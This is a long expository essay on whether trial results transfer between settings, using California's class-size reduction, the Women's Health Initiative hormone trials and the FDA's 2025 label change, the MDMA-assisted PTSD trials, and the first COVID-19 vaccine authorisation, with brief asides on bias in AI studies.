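Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie use California as a leading example in *Evidence-Based Policy: A Practical Guide to Doing It Better* (2012). They compare a cause to one ingredient of a cake, which produces nothing without the others. Small classes may help children learn, but only with a competent teacher and a suitable room. An argument that the policy will work in California therefore needs three premises:

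1. Small classes raised achievement in Tennessee.
2. Small classes can play the same causal role in California.
3. California has the supporting conditions that they need.

STAR established only the first. CfEY's *Causation in Evidence-Based Policymaking and Education* (2021) uses the same case to explain Cartwright and Hardie's tools to people who work in education. A trial may not even show which conditions its result depended on. Every STAR teacher was certified, so the trial could not show whether certification mattered. The researchers did test a training course for teachers, which made no difference to achievement.

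The missing conditions probably explain only part of the gap between the two states. In the programme's second year, 12.5% of teachers in these grades lacked full certification. Even if small classes did nothing for those teachers' pupils, the average benefit would fall by only an eighth. It would fall further only if the new teachers taught worse than the teachers these children would otherwise have had. That harm would come from the hiring itself, separate from whether small classes work.

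In *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, Jepsen and Rivkin (2009) estimated these two effects separately, using year-to-year changes in class size that came from the programme and from normal changes in enrolment. Smaller classes raised achievement in mathematics and reading, but the growing share of teachers with neither experience nor full certification reduced the benefit, especially in schools with many poor and minority pupils. An earlier version, *What is the Tradeoff Between Smaller Classes and Teacher Quality?*, found that the decline in teacher quality cancelled the benefit in some schools with mostly black pupils.

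Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a small class raises each pupil's score by 5 points and an unqualified teacher lowers it by 10. With 4.3% of teachers unqualified, the average gain is 5 − 0.43, or about 4.6 points. With 21.2%, it is 5 − 2.12, or about 2.9. If half of a school's teachers were unqualified, the average gain there would be zero.

Jepsen and Rivkin's findings suggest that smaller classes helped in California, as they seem to have done in Tennessee, but California's policy also changed who was teaching. The two researchers had to assume that nothing else important changed along with class size. Random assignment would have made that assumption much safer. The official evaluators looked for a link between teachers' qualifications and pupils' progress in a few districts and found no consistent pattern, though their data were limited.

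Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that the benefit can transfer. Wisconsin phased in classes of 15 over five years in high-poverty schools and found significant gains, with minority pupils benefiting most. It also required a rigorous curriculum and teacher development, so the gains can't all be credited to class size. *Class Size Reduction Research*, a list compiled by the campaign group Class Size Matters, which advocates smaller classes, quotes a study of New York City that found effects similar in size to STAR's.

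Tennessee had less success when it applied its own trial's result. *Does a successful experiment lead to successful policy?* reports that the state followed nearly all the principles of evidence-based policy, then gave its 17 poorest districts $5 million for smaller classes. The study found no evidence that scores rose, and the districts may not have reduced their class sizes at all. A later reform cut the average class from 26 pupils to 25. A trial's result may not carry over, even within the same state, if schools don't make the change the trial tested.

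### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel described a more general difficulty, which he called the *extrapolator's circle*, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To know that Tennessee's result holds in California, one seems to need to know how small classes affect pupils there, but anyone who knew that would not need the Tennessee trial. Trott argues in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that research on large language models faces many problems of the same kind.

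One proposed solution is to assume that two places are alike unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Steel considers this too weak, because populations often differ in ways that matter. Reasons to doubt that California was like Tennessee were easy to find, and the assumption offers no guidance on what to do in that case.

Steel's own proposal is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out the steps by which the cause produces its effect in the place they studied, then compare the two places only at steps where a difference is likely and would matter. This avoids the circle because it requires only partial knowledge of the target. Researchers can often check a late step alone, since any earlier difference that matters should show up there.

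For class sizes, the steps might be fewer pupils, more individual attention, less disruption and then more learning. California's teachers reported more individual attention and fewer behaviour problems in smaller classes, although they covered about the same material. But Bohrnstedt and Stecher note that researchers didn't understand well why small classes had helped in Tennessee, so there was no reliable list of steps to compare. The method could also have missed the teacher shortage, which came from hiring for thousands of classrooms at once rather than from anything that happens inside a small class.

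Cartwright and Hardie's approach is to list the supporting conditions and check for each one. It suits this case better, because a state can count its certified teachers and spare classrooms without knowing what small classes do for its pupils. But the list may be incomplete. California might have found enough teachers and rooms and then discovered that children still learning English, who made up more than a third of its youngest pupils, needed something else.

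A trial in California would have helped with unknown conditions of that sort, and it would have tested classes of 20, which STAR never did. But fifty schools could probably have hired enough certified teachers without straining the state's supply, so a small trial would not have revealed the shortage either. California needed to run a trial and also count the certified teachers available statewide.

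Khosrowi (2021), in *What's successful extrapolation*, builds on Steel's circle and points out that some extrapolations are much harder than others. It was fairly easy to predict that the benefit in California would be smaller than in Tennessee, but much harder to predict how much smaller.

### What California could have checked

The most useful check was to divide 29 by 20, which shows that cutting classes from 29 pupils to 20 takes 1.45 times as many classes, and so about 45% more teachers and rooms. The number of teachers rose by 46%, partly because enrolment was growing. In the spring of 1996, California already had crowded schools and a worsening shortage of certified teachers, and STAR's report had listed the trial's entry conditions six years earlier. Legislators could have seen, without estimating a probability of transfer like the health service's 80%, that many schools would fail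 to meet those conditions.

They could also have asked whether a class of 20 was small enough. Cutting classes from 29 pupils to 15, the size that STAR tested, takes about 93% more teachers, so the 45% increase needed for classes of 20 would have put nearly half of the pupils in classes of 15 instead. The state could have started with schools in the poorest areas, where Tennessee's results suggested the largest gains.

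California could also have tested its pupils before the programme began and drawn lots to decide which schools reduced their classes first. There were too few teachers, so some schools would have had to wait anyway, and a lottery would have made them a fair comparison group. But waiting would have kept pupils in the country's largest classes for longer, and the tax windfall might not have lasted.

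In 2002, Bohrnstedt and Stecher recommended randomised trials of alternative programmes. By then California faced a deficit of up to $23.5 billion, and 97% of pupils in these grades were already in smaller classes. None of the 38 districts the evaluators surveyed was thinking of giving up smaller classes in the near future.

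## A sound trial of the wrong age group: hormone therapy and the Women's Health Initiative

California's schools differed from Tennessee's in several ways. The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a research programme on the health of older American women, is a simpler case, because the women in its hormone trials differed mainly in age from the women affected by the decisions that followed.

At menopause, usually around age 50, a woman's ovaries produce much less oestrogen and her periods stop. Many women then have hot flushes, night sweats and broken sleep, which hormone therapy relieves by replacing the oestrogen. Women who still have a uterus also take a second hormone, a progestin, because oestrogen alone can cause cancer of the lining of the uterus. OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) reports that more than one in four American women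 took hormones in the 1990s, on the assumption that they would also reduce heart disease and dementia.

The WHI was designed to test whether hormones prevent chronic disease. Its first results appeared in *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Rossouw, Anderson and colleagues, 2002). The main outcome was coronary heart disease, mostly heart attacks. Rossouw and colleagues wrote that the trial did not address the short-term risks and benefits of treating menopausal symptoms.

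To study prevention, the researchers recruited women aged 50 to 79. Their average age was 63, and about two thirds were 60 or older. Only about one in eight had moderate or severe hot flushes or night sweats when they joined. Women who want treatment for such symptoms are typically around 50. The sample therefore suited decisions about giving older women hormones to prevent disease, but it was a poor basis for deciding whether to treat a 51-year-old's symptoms.

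### The results of 2002

Between 1993 and 1998, 40 clinics randomly assigned 16,608 women with a uterus to a daily tablet of oestrogen and progestin (8,506 women) or a placebo (8,102). The researchers planned to follow them for about 8.5 years. An independent board checked the results every six months, and on 31 May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, it recommended stopping the trial. The evidence of extra breast cancers had crossed a limit set in advance, and a combined count of serious illnesses and deaths also pointed to overall harm.

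| Outcome | Yearly cases per 10,000 women on hormones | Yearly cases per 10,000 on placebo | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 37 | 30 | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) |
| Breast cancer | 38 | 30 | 1.26 (1.00–1.59) |
| Stroke | 29 | 21 | 1.41 (1.07–1.85) |
| Blood clot in the lung | 16 | 8 | 2.13 (1.39–3.25) |
| Bowel cancer | 10 | 16 | 0.63 (0.43–0.92) |
| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 | 0.66 (0.45–0.98) |

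A hazard ratio compares how quickly cases occur in the two groups, so 1.29 means the rate was 29% higher in the hormone group. The interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

The relative risks sound more alarming than the absolute ones. A 29% increase in heart disease meant seven more cases a year per 10,000 women. All the outcomes in the combined count added up to 19 more events a year per 10,000 women. Death rates were almost the same in both groups.

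The trial had weaknesses. In the hormone group, 42% of the women stopped taking their tablets at some point, and by the sixth year about 11% of the placebo group had started taking hormones prescribed by their own doctors. Both changes made the groups more alike, so the trial may have underestimated the harms and the benefits. Clinic gynaecologists also learned what 3,444 women in the hormone group and 548 in the placebo group were taking, mostly so that they could manage bleeding, but the doctors who classified the illnesses did not know which treatment each woman was receiving. These weaknesses do not make it credible that the tablet prevents heart disease, and the trial was enough to justify no longer prescribing it for that purpose.

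### Healthier women took hormones

Earlier evidence had suggested the opposite. According to *Advances in hormone replacement therapy*, more than 40 observational studies, in which women chose for themselves whether to take hormones, found 40–50% less heart disease among women who had used them than among those who never had.

One likely reason is *healthy-user bias*. Women who took hormones tended to be wealthier and better educated than other women and to see doctors more often, so they would probably have had less heart disease even without hormones. Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose hormones have no effect on the heart, and that heart disease develops each year in 10 of every 10,000 healthy women and 50 of every 10,000 less healthy women. If 80% of hormone users are healthy, their rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 per 10,000. If only 40% of other women are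 healthy, their rate is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 50 = 34 per 10,000. Users would then have 47% less heart disease than other women.

Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as smoking, but not for those they haven't. Random assignment deals with both. In the WHI trial, the two groups had nearly the same average age, weight and blood pressure, and 10.5% of each group smoked. Unmeasured differences can bias any study in which people decide whether to take part, including AI studies that rely on volunteers.

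A competing explanation, the *timing hypothesis*, is that oestrogen protects healthy arteries but harms diseased ones. Women in the observational studies had usually started hormones near menopause, whereas nearly two thirds of those in the WHI trial were at least ten years past it. If the hypothesis is correct, the results of both kinds of study could be correct for the women they included. Healthy-user bias and timing could also each explain part of the disagreement. The obvious test is to look at the youngest women in the trial.

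### Sixty-five cases of heart disease

A third of the participants, 5,522 women, were in their fifties. These are their results from the final count for the period when women were taking the tablets.

| Outcome at ages 50–59 | Cases on hormones | Cases on placebo | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 38 | 27 | 1.34 (0.82–2.19) |
| Breast cancer | 55 | 42 | 1.21 (0.81–1.80) |
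| Hip fracture | 1 | 5 | 0.17 (0.02–1.45) |
| Death from any cause | 35 | 48 | 0.67 (0.43–1.04) |

Every interval includes 1. The heart disease figures are compatible with an 18% reduction and also with more than twice the risk.

The intervals are wide because precision depends on the number of cases rather than the number of women. For two groups of similar size, the interval is found approximately by dividing and multiplying the hazard ratio by

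exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)),

where a and b are the numbers of cases. With 38 and 27 cases, this factor is about 1.64, which gives an interval from 0.82 to about 2.2. Heart disease is uncommon at this age, so a third of the women supplied only 65 of the trial's 355 cases. To bring the factor down to 1.2, just enough to distinguish a 20% increase from no effect, researchers would need about 460 cases. At the rate seen in this trial, that would take some 39,000 women in their fifties, followed for as long as these women were. That is more than the WHI enrolled in both of its hormone trials.

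Even the result for all ages became less certain. In the final count, the hazard ratio for heart disease fell from 1.29 to 1.18, with an interval of 0.95 to 1.45. That interval still rules out a reduction close to the 40–50% found in the observational studies, at least for women like those in the trial as a whole.

Rossouw and colleagues had found no noteworthy differences in effect between age groups, and concluded that the results probably applied to healthy women throughout the 50–79 range. That was a reasonable default, but there were so few cases among the younger women that the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

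The answer also depends on whether researchers group the women by age or by years since menopause. By age, the hazard ratios for heart disease were 1.34 for women in their fifties, 1.01 for those in their sixties and 1.31 for those in their seventies, which does not support the timing hypothesis. By years since menopause, *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* gives 0.89 for women less than 10 years past it, 1.22 for those 10 to 19 years past it and 1.71 for those 20 or more years past it, which is what the hypothesis predicts. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a review from June 2026, traces the hypothesis to subgroup analyses that researchers did after the trial. The more subgroups researchers examine, the more likely they are to find a pattern by chance. If a treatment does nothing and they make 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one "significant"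 result at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The strongest evidence for early treatment comes from the second WHI trial, which gave oestrogen alone to women who had had their uterus removed. *Cardiovascular health and the menopausal woman* cites the results for the trial's younger participants as evidence that oestrogen protects the heart. *Risks, Benefits, and Treatment Modalities of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* gives a hazard ratio of 0.60 for women in their fifties. That is promising, but it is based on only 56 cases, and the interval, from 0.35 to 1.04, includes the possibility of no effect.

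Age makes a clearer difference to absolute risk. On placebo, about 17 in 10,000 women in their fifties developed heart disease each year, compared with 63 in 10,000 women in their seventies. The same 30% increase would therefore add 5 cases in the younger group and 19 in the older. Across all monitored outcomes, combined hormones added 12 events a year per 10,000 women in their fifties and 38 per 10,000 women in their seventies. The figure of 12 is uncertain, with an interval from roughly 10 fewer events to 36 more.

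For prevention, a net increase in serious illness is enough to reject hormones, because avoiding illness was the only purpose. A woman with severe symptoms also gains relief. Among women aged 50 to 54 who had moderate or severe hot flushes or night sweats at the start, about 16% of those on combined hormones still had them a year later, compared with 45% on placebo. Because the gain is larger and the likely loss smaller, a risk that rules out hormones for prevention may be acceptable for treating symptoms. She might reasonably accept 12, or even 36, extra events per 10,000 women a year.

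### One warning for every product

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put boxed warnings, its most prominent kind, on hormone products in 2003, according to Manatt's *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy* (2025). The FDA also asked for a boxed warning about dementia, according to The Pink Sheet's *Hormone Therapy Labeling Should Include "Black Box" Warning On Dementia Risk*. The evidence came from the WHI Memory Study, in which 40 women on combined hormones and 21 on placebo developed probable dementia. Everyone in that study was at least 65, but the warning went on products that women of 50 used.

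The warnings also covered products that the WHI had not tested. The combined trial used one tablet at one dose, and Rossouw and colleagues cautioned that the results did not necessarily apply to lower doses, other hormones or skin patches. OPB reports that all oestrogen drugs still carried the boxed warning. That included oestrogen taken alone, although women who took it in the second trial had about 21% fewer breast cancers over 13 years than those on placebo.

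Prescriptions fell sharply among women of all ages. According to the FDA, about 2 million American women aged 46 to 65 received a prescription for hormone therapy in 2020, when about 41 million were aged 45 to 64. The agency considers this a small fraction of those who could benefit, though the figures don't show how many had symptoms bad enough to need treatment. OPB dates the decline to the publication of the first results in 2002, before the boxed warnings. Publicity about the trial probably caused much of the decline, so removing the warnings may not reverse it.

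### The reversal of November 2025

On 10 November 2025, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warnings. It kept the boxed warning about cancer of the lining of the uterus on oestrogen-only products that act throughout the body. The risks of heart disease and breast cancer are still listed in a less prominent part of the label, according to a separate FDA notice.

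The new labels for hormone products that act throughout the body advise women to consider starting them before age 60 or within ten years of menopause. The Medical Letter, a bulletin on medicines, reports that these labels will include the WHI results for women aged 50 to 59 and omit the earlier advice to use the lowest dose for the shortest time. The FDA approved the first six labels on 12 February 2026, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *FDA updates labels on multiple menopausal hormone therapies* (2026). By then, 29 companies had submitted label changes.

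The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA, justified the change by citing the average age of the women in the trial, 63, which is more than a decade past the usual age of menopause. That is a good reason to doubt that the absolute risks apply to younger women. JoAnn Manson, a WHI investigator, told OPB that the boxed warning "scares everyone away" and that without it people might pay more attention to how the findings differ by age and health.

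Other parts of the official case are weaker. HHS called the increase in breast cancer statistically non-significant. In 2002 the confidence interval started at exactly 1.00, but the monitoring test chosen in advance had clearly crossed its limit. After 13 years, the hazard ratio was 1.28, with an interval from 1.11 to 1.48. HHS also described the trial's formulation as no longer in common use, yet the same press release announced a generic version of the oestrogen in that tablet and called the brand-name drug widely used.

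HHS went further and promoted hormones as a way to prevent disease. It said that women who start within ten years of menopause have lower mortality, and that they may cut their risk of cardiovascular disease by as much as 50% and of Alzheimer's disease by 35%. The mortality claim has some support. Across the two WHI trials, 70 women in their fifties died while on hormones and 98 while on placebo. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large in a single comparison, but this was one of many subgroup results, and the gap shrank after the women stopped treatment. *Menopausal hormone therapy and long-term all-cause and cause-specific mortality* (Manson, Aragaki and Rossouw, 2017) found no effect on mortality over 18 years across participants of all ages.

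The claim of a 50% reduction in cardiovascular disease is much harder to defend. Women in their fifties who took combined hormones in the WHI had more heart disease than those on placebo, although the difference could easily be due to chance. The old observational studies reported a reduction close to 50%, and the WHI trial was set up to check that finding. *Vintage Data, Modern Misinformation*, an article in the women's health newsletter The Vajenda, objects that the FDA based its claims about the heart, bones and brain on three old publications when newer and better studies exist.

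A statement on the WHI's own website accuses the FDA of failing in its duty to give doctors and women reliable information. It urges experts to prioritize clinical trials over "flawed observational studies", and points out that other hormone products lack trial evidence as comprehensive as the WHI's. So if the WHI's results don't transfer to newer patches or lower doses, both the harms and the benefits of those products are uncertain.

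The new labels can be right about symptoms even if the claims about prevention are wrong. For a healthy woman near menopause with severe hot flushes, the evidence supports hormone therapy as a reasonable option, and a frightening boxed warning based on data from much older women may mislead her. The results from the trial's youngest group do not justify giving hormones to women without symptoms to protect their hearts or brains. Doing so would repeat the mistake of the 1990s, this time relying on a subgroup as well as observational evidence.

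The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) also objected that the FDA relied on an ad hoc panel instead of a formal advisory committee, and that its "comprehensive review" of the literature had apparently not been published by late February 2026. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, had promised that the staff's review would appear later. A person with direct knowledge of the agency's plans told ABC 17 News that Makary was referring to an opinion article he had co-written in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to the article's disclosures, he earns royalties from a book with a chapter on hormone therapy. Without a published review, outsiders can't see how the agency weighed a few dozen cases in young women against hundreds in older ones.

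## Trials that rest on what patients say: MDMA-assisted therapy

In the WHI trials, doctors could confirm a heart attack or a broken hip without relying on the woman's account. They can't do that for most symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition that can follow violence, sexual assault or a threat of death. People with PTSD may have nightmares, relive the event, avoid reminders of it or blame themselves for it. A partner may notice the broken sleep and bad temper, but only the patient knows how often the memories return and how distressing they are, so researchers could hardly study PTSD treatments without self-report.

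The FDA has approved two drugs for PTSD, sertraline and paroxetine, but response rates rarely exceed 60%. MDMA, the illegal drug also known as ecstasy, makes people feel more open and less afraid. Its advocates think this helps patients face traumatic memories in therapy. The Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS) led the research and created a company, Lykos Therapeutics, to bring the treatment to market.

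### Two trials with the same design

Lykos's application relied mainly on two phase 3 trials, normally the last trials before a company seeks approval. *MDMA-assisted therapy for severe PTSD* (Mitchell, Bogenschutz and colleagues, 2021) reported the first, and *MDMA-assisted therapy for moderate to severe PTSD* (Mitchell, Ot’alora G. and colleagues, 2023) reported the second. In both, researchers randomly assigned patients to MDMA or an inactive placebo. Both groups had the same therapy: three preparatory sessions, three eight-hour sessions on MDMA or placebo held about a month apart, and nine sessions to talk through the experience.

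The main outcome was the score from a structured interview called CAPS-5. The interviewer asks about 20 symptoms and scores each from 0 to 4 by intensity and frequency, so the total runs from 0 to 80. A total of 35 or more counts as severe. The interviewers worked by video, did not know which treatment a patient had received, and never interviewed the same patient twice. In the first trial, different interviewers' scores agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98. This shows that they scored the same answers consistently, but not that the answers were accurate.

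| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 90, all with severe PTSD | 104, with moderate or severe PTSD |
| Average fall in score on MDMA | 24.5 | 23.7 |
| Average fall in score on placebo | 12.6 | 14.8 |
| Difference (95% interval) | 11.9 (6.3–17.4) | 8.9 (4.1–13.7) |
| Effect size, in standard deviations | 0.91 | 0.7 |
| No longer had PTSD, on MDMA | 28 of 42 | 37 of 52 |
| No longer had PTSD, on placebo | 12 of 37 | 20 of 42 |

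Earlier trials of sertraline and paroxetine had found effect sizes between 0.09 and 0.56, though nobody had compared either drug directly with MDMA. Public Citizen objected that the differences of 9 and 12 points either missed or barely reached the 10 points that the FDA and Lykos had agreed was a meaningful improvement. But that threshold applies to the change in one patient's score over time, not to the difference between two groups that both received therapy.

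### Patients who could tell what they had taken

MDMA's effects are so noticeable that most patients knew whether they had taken it, and the therapists could probably tell too. At the end of the second trial, 49 of 52 patients in the MDMA group believed they had received the drug, and 33 of 44 in the placebo group believed they had not. Farchione (2024) reported in *Midomafetamine Capsules*, the FDA's slides for its outside advisers, that 41 of those 49 were certain. Researchers call it *functional unblinding* when a drug's effects reveal who took it.

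The FDA had raised the problem in 2016, according to its later briefing document (FDA, 2024). It suggested giving the comparison group either a low dose of MDMA or niacin, a vitamin with noticeable physical effects. The sponsor replied that niacin could worsen PTSD symptoms and that low doses of MDMA had made some patients more anxious. Mitchell and colleagues added that, in earlier trials, patients on low doses had done worse than patients on an inactive placebo, so a low-dose comparison would have made the full dose look better. This is a good reason not to rely on a low-dose group alone. A trial with both a low-dose group and a placebo group would have needed more patients, but it could have shown how much the result depended on the choice of comparison.

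A correct guess doesn't prove that expectations caused the improvement. The researchers asked for the guesses at the end of the trial, when patients already knew whether they felt better. Of the 52 in the MDMA group, 45 gave a positive mental or emotional effect as a reason for their guess. Some may have guessed MDMA because they had recovered.

### Hope and disappointment

Patients may describe the same symptoms as milder if they think they received a promising drug, or as worse if they think they missed out. Expectation can also bring real relief. Patients' answers are then accurate, but MDMA gets credit for an improvement caused by their expectations.

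Small changes in how patients answered could have produced a large difference in the totals. The second trial's 8.9-point difference, spread over 20 symptoms, is about 0.45 points per symptom on a scale from 0 to 4. If patients on MDMA understated each symptom by a little over 0.2 points on average, and patients on placebo overstated each by the same amount, that would account for the whole difference. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the trial can't rule it out because the researchers did not measure patients' expectations.

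Mitchell and colleagues gave three reasons to think expectations had a limited effect in the second trial. The two groups' scores did not diverge after the first drug session, when most patients on MDMA would already have felt its effects. Patients who dropped out of the placebo group did not all do so after that session, as they might have if they had left out of disappointment. And some patients guessed wrongly which treatment they had received. The first reason is the most persuasive, though the first dose was the lowest, and disappointment could have built up over three sessions. The third adds little because only one of the 52 patients in the MDMA group believed they had taken placebo.

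### Why more patients would not solve the problem

Self-reports contain both random errors and biases shared by everyone in a group. A patient may sleep badly before the interview, or misremember how many flashbacks she had that month. Random errors like these make some scores too high and others too low, so they tend to cancel out as the number of patients grows. A shared bias pushes all the scores in the same direction, so averaging more of them doesn't remove it.

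Suppose that MDMA does nothing, but hope lowers every score in the MDMA group by 3 points and disappointment raises every score in the placebo group by 2. On average, the trial will find a benefit of 5 points. Suppose also that patients' changes in score have a standard deviation of 11.5, about the same as in the first trial. With n patients in each group, the 95% interval extends on either side of the result by

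1.96 × 11.5 × √(2/n).

| Patients in each group | Typical result | 95% interval | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.5 to 9.5 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0 |

The larger trial removes nearly all the random error but none of the bias, so its estimate is more precise but still wrong. Repeating the trial with the same design doesn't remove the bias either. The second MDMA trial makes it much less likely that the first result was a fluke, but patients in both trials could tell what they had taken.

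Bias cancels out if both groups share it equally. If hope lowered every score in both groups by 3 points, the difference between the groups would still be correct. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that random assignment should have made expectations equal, which is true at the start of a trial, but expectations stop being equal once patients can tell what they have taken. In a survey without a comparison group, the bias cannot cancel out at all, whether software developers are estimating how much AI speeds up their work or users are rating a chatbot.

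### Who volunteered and who came back

About 40% of the patients had taken MDMA before they joined, 29 of the 90 in the first trial and 48 of the 104 in the second. An FDA analysis of a national survey found that 16% of people with moderate mental illness in the past year had ever used it, as had 21% of those with severe mental illness. Patients also had to contact the first trial's clinics themselves. People who already thought well of MDMA were probably more likely to do so, and those who had used it could recognise its effects more easily.

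The protocols allowed people who had used MDMA before to take part. After random assignment, they made up 40% of the MDMA group and 39% of the placebo group across the two trials, so an imbalance in previous use doesn't explain the benefit. But the result may not transfer to patients who have never tried MDMA and are nervous about it.

The follow-up study had a similar problem. Patients came for a single visit at least six months after their trial ended, and some came more than two years after. About a quarter of the patients never joined, and they had been doing worse. At their last assessment in the trials, patients in the MDMA group who later joined the follow-up averaged 15.9, compared with 25.4 for those who did not. In the placebo group the averages were 24.9 and 35.8. The follow-up therefore made both groups look healthier than they were. It probably did not create the gap between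 them, which was already 9.0 points among those who joined and 10.4 among those who didn't.

Among the MDMA patients who returned, scores had fallen by a further 5.5 points after the first trial and 3.6 after the second. But 17 of the 75 had taken MDMA, ketamine or a similar drug outside the research in the meantime, and so had 13 of the 67 from the placebo group. FDA statisticians discarded the scores recorded after such use and estimated what they would have been without it. They still found no sign that the MDMA groups had relapsed on average, but they assumed that patients with missing scores had fared like similar patients whose scores they had. By the time they returned, patients from the first trial also knew which treatment they had received.

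Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that they had followed patients for no more than two months after treatment and that long-term data were still to come. The results suggest that the benefit lasts, but they are weak evidence for a treatment that patients would take three times and then stop.

### Effects that nobody wrote down

The researchers recorded nausea, tight muscles and anxiety, but they did not systematically record effects that patients or therapists considered pleasant, such as euphoria. The FDA wanted those records because euphoria is a sign that people may misuse a drug, and because a patient who feels good may still be unfit to travel home. Without the records, the FDA could not tell how long patients in the trials had been impaired.

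Mitchell and colleagues said they had deliberately not asked about such expected effects, to avoid biasing the data on side effects. Lykos said it had taken "adverse" to mean unfavourable, according to *Unpacking FDA’s MDMA Rejection Letter and the Road Ahead for Lykos*, an article in the trade publication Psychedelic Alpha. Rick Doblin, the founder of MAPS, said he had assumed the company was gathering everything the FDA wanted. Mitchell told the publication that the follow-up study had asked patients about craving and later use of MDMA.

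Those answers help assess misuse, which already had a large literature, but they don't show when a patient could safely leave the clinic. The FDA had told the sponsor in March 2017 to document effects related to potential abuse. The trials collected too little self-report, which is harder to excuse than the failure of blinding because therapists were already sitting with each patient for eight hours and could have asked.

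### The vote and the refusal

On 4 June 2024, a committee of outside advisers to the FDA voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show the treatment to be effective, and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks, according to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024). Some members thought that expectations and unblinding could explain the entire short-term result. The two who considered the treatment effective shared this concern but thought the effects were too large to dismiss.

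The second vote was premised on the FDA imposing strict conditions. Clinics would have had to monitor each patient for at least eight hours, with two healthcare providers on site, and enrol everyone in a registry. The registry could have revealed accidents and other serious harm, but without a comparison group it could not have settled whether MDMA worked.

The FDA refused approval on 8 August 2024. In its letter, the FDA (2024) gave three main reasons:

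1. The company had failed to record "positive" effects, and inspectors had found other unreported side effects, so the safety data were unreliable.
2. The trials had not shown that the benefit lasted beyond 18 weeks from the start.
3. The high share of previous MDMA users suggested that the patients were unrepresentative and expected to benefit.

Unblinding had dominated the committee's discussion, but it appears only as part of the third reason. The FDA recommended a new randomised trial with blinded long-term follow-up, few or no previous users, and a measure of patients' expectations at the start. It also suggested considering a low-dose group and asking patients and therapists to guess which treatment the patient had received. Lykos called the request for another trial deeply disappointing and planned to ask the FDA to reconsider, according to Psychiatric Times' *FDA Issues CRL to Lykos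 for MDMA-Assisted Therapy* (2024).

When the FDA published the letter in September 2025, Doblin accused the agency of changing its requirements, as BioSpace's *With Lykos MDMA Rejection Letter Out* reported. He had a point about the trial design, because in 2017 the FDA had formally agreed to the first trial's protocol, including the inactive placebo, though it had warned that blinding might fail and that its agreement did not guarantee approval. His accusation is much weaker on the other points, because the FDA had asked for records of abuse-related effects before the trials began and had told the company in 2022 that the planned follow-up study was inadequate.

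By the time the letter became public, the company had renamed itself Resilient Therapeutics, and the FDA had still not approved the treatment. The review *Psychedelic assisted psychotherapy (2020–2025)* describes the same two phase 3 trials.

### When a patient's word is enough

Patients' accounts were good evidence, and the best available to the FDA, that the people in these trials were ill and that most of them felt better 18 weeks later. Even in the placebo group of the second trial, 29 of 42 patients improved by at least 10 points. Patients' accounts would also have been the best evidence of how the drug felt and how long its effects lasted.

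Patients' accounts are much weaker evidence of how much of the improvement MDMA caused, because measuring that requires comparing two groups that mostly knew which treatment they had received. The benefit was large in both trials and shows no clear sign of fading, so MDMA probably helps some patients. But its true effect could be well below the reported 9 to 12 points, and the confidence intervals don't account for this uncertainty. Measures such as recorded sleep or days at work could help check patients' answers, although expectations can change behaviour too. A new trial could narrow the uncertainty further by measuring patients' hopes before the first dose and testing whether the most hopeful improved most.

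## A narrow trial that was enough: the first COVID-19 vaccine authorisation

Diagnosing COVID-19 depends much less on the patient's word than diagnosing PTSD does, because a laboratory can detect the virus in a nasal swab. In 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech tested a vaccine made of mRNA, genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a protein found on the virus's surface. The immune system then learns to recognise the virus. No licensed vaccine had used mRNA before. The FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 11 December 2020, although researchers had followed the typical participant for only about two months after the second dose.

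### Eight cases against 162

From late July 2020, researchers randomly assigned 43,548 people aged 16 or over to two injections, three weeks apart, of either the vaccine or a salt water placebo. Of these, 21,720 received the vaccine and 21,728 the placebo. About three quarters of them lived in the United States. The researchers counted someone as a case of COVID-19 if they had at least one symptom, such as a fever or a cough, and a positive laboratory test. The main count began seven days after the second dose.

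The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020) gives the results up to 14 November. Among participants with no sign of earlier infection, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group had developed COVID-19. The two groups were almost the same size, so vaccine efficacy, the share of cases that a vaccine prevents, was about 1 − 8/162, or 95% (95% interval 90.3% to 97.6%).

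Pfizer enrolled about 30,000 people and then another 14,000 several months later, so the median follow-up across all participants was under two months. The FDA's safety review focused on the 37,586 who had enrolled by 9 October, whose median follow-up was two months.

### What the trial left open

| Question | Evidence in mid-November 2020 |
|---|---|
| Is the vaccine safe in pregnancy? | 12 pregnancies in the vaccine group, with outcomes unknown |
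| Does it protect children? | No efficacy data for anyone under 16 |
| How long does protection last? | About two months of follow-up |
| Does it stop people infecting others? | Very little data |
| Does it prevent severe illness? | 10 severe cases after the first dose, 9 of them on placebo |

The trial also had little data on very old people, who had the most to gain. Among participants aged 75 and over, five on placebo and none on the vaccine fell ill. The estimated efficacy in this group was 100%, with an interval from −13% to 100%.

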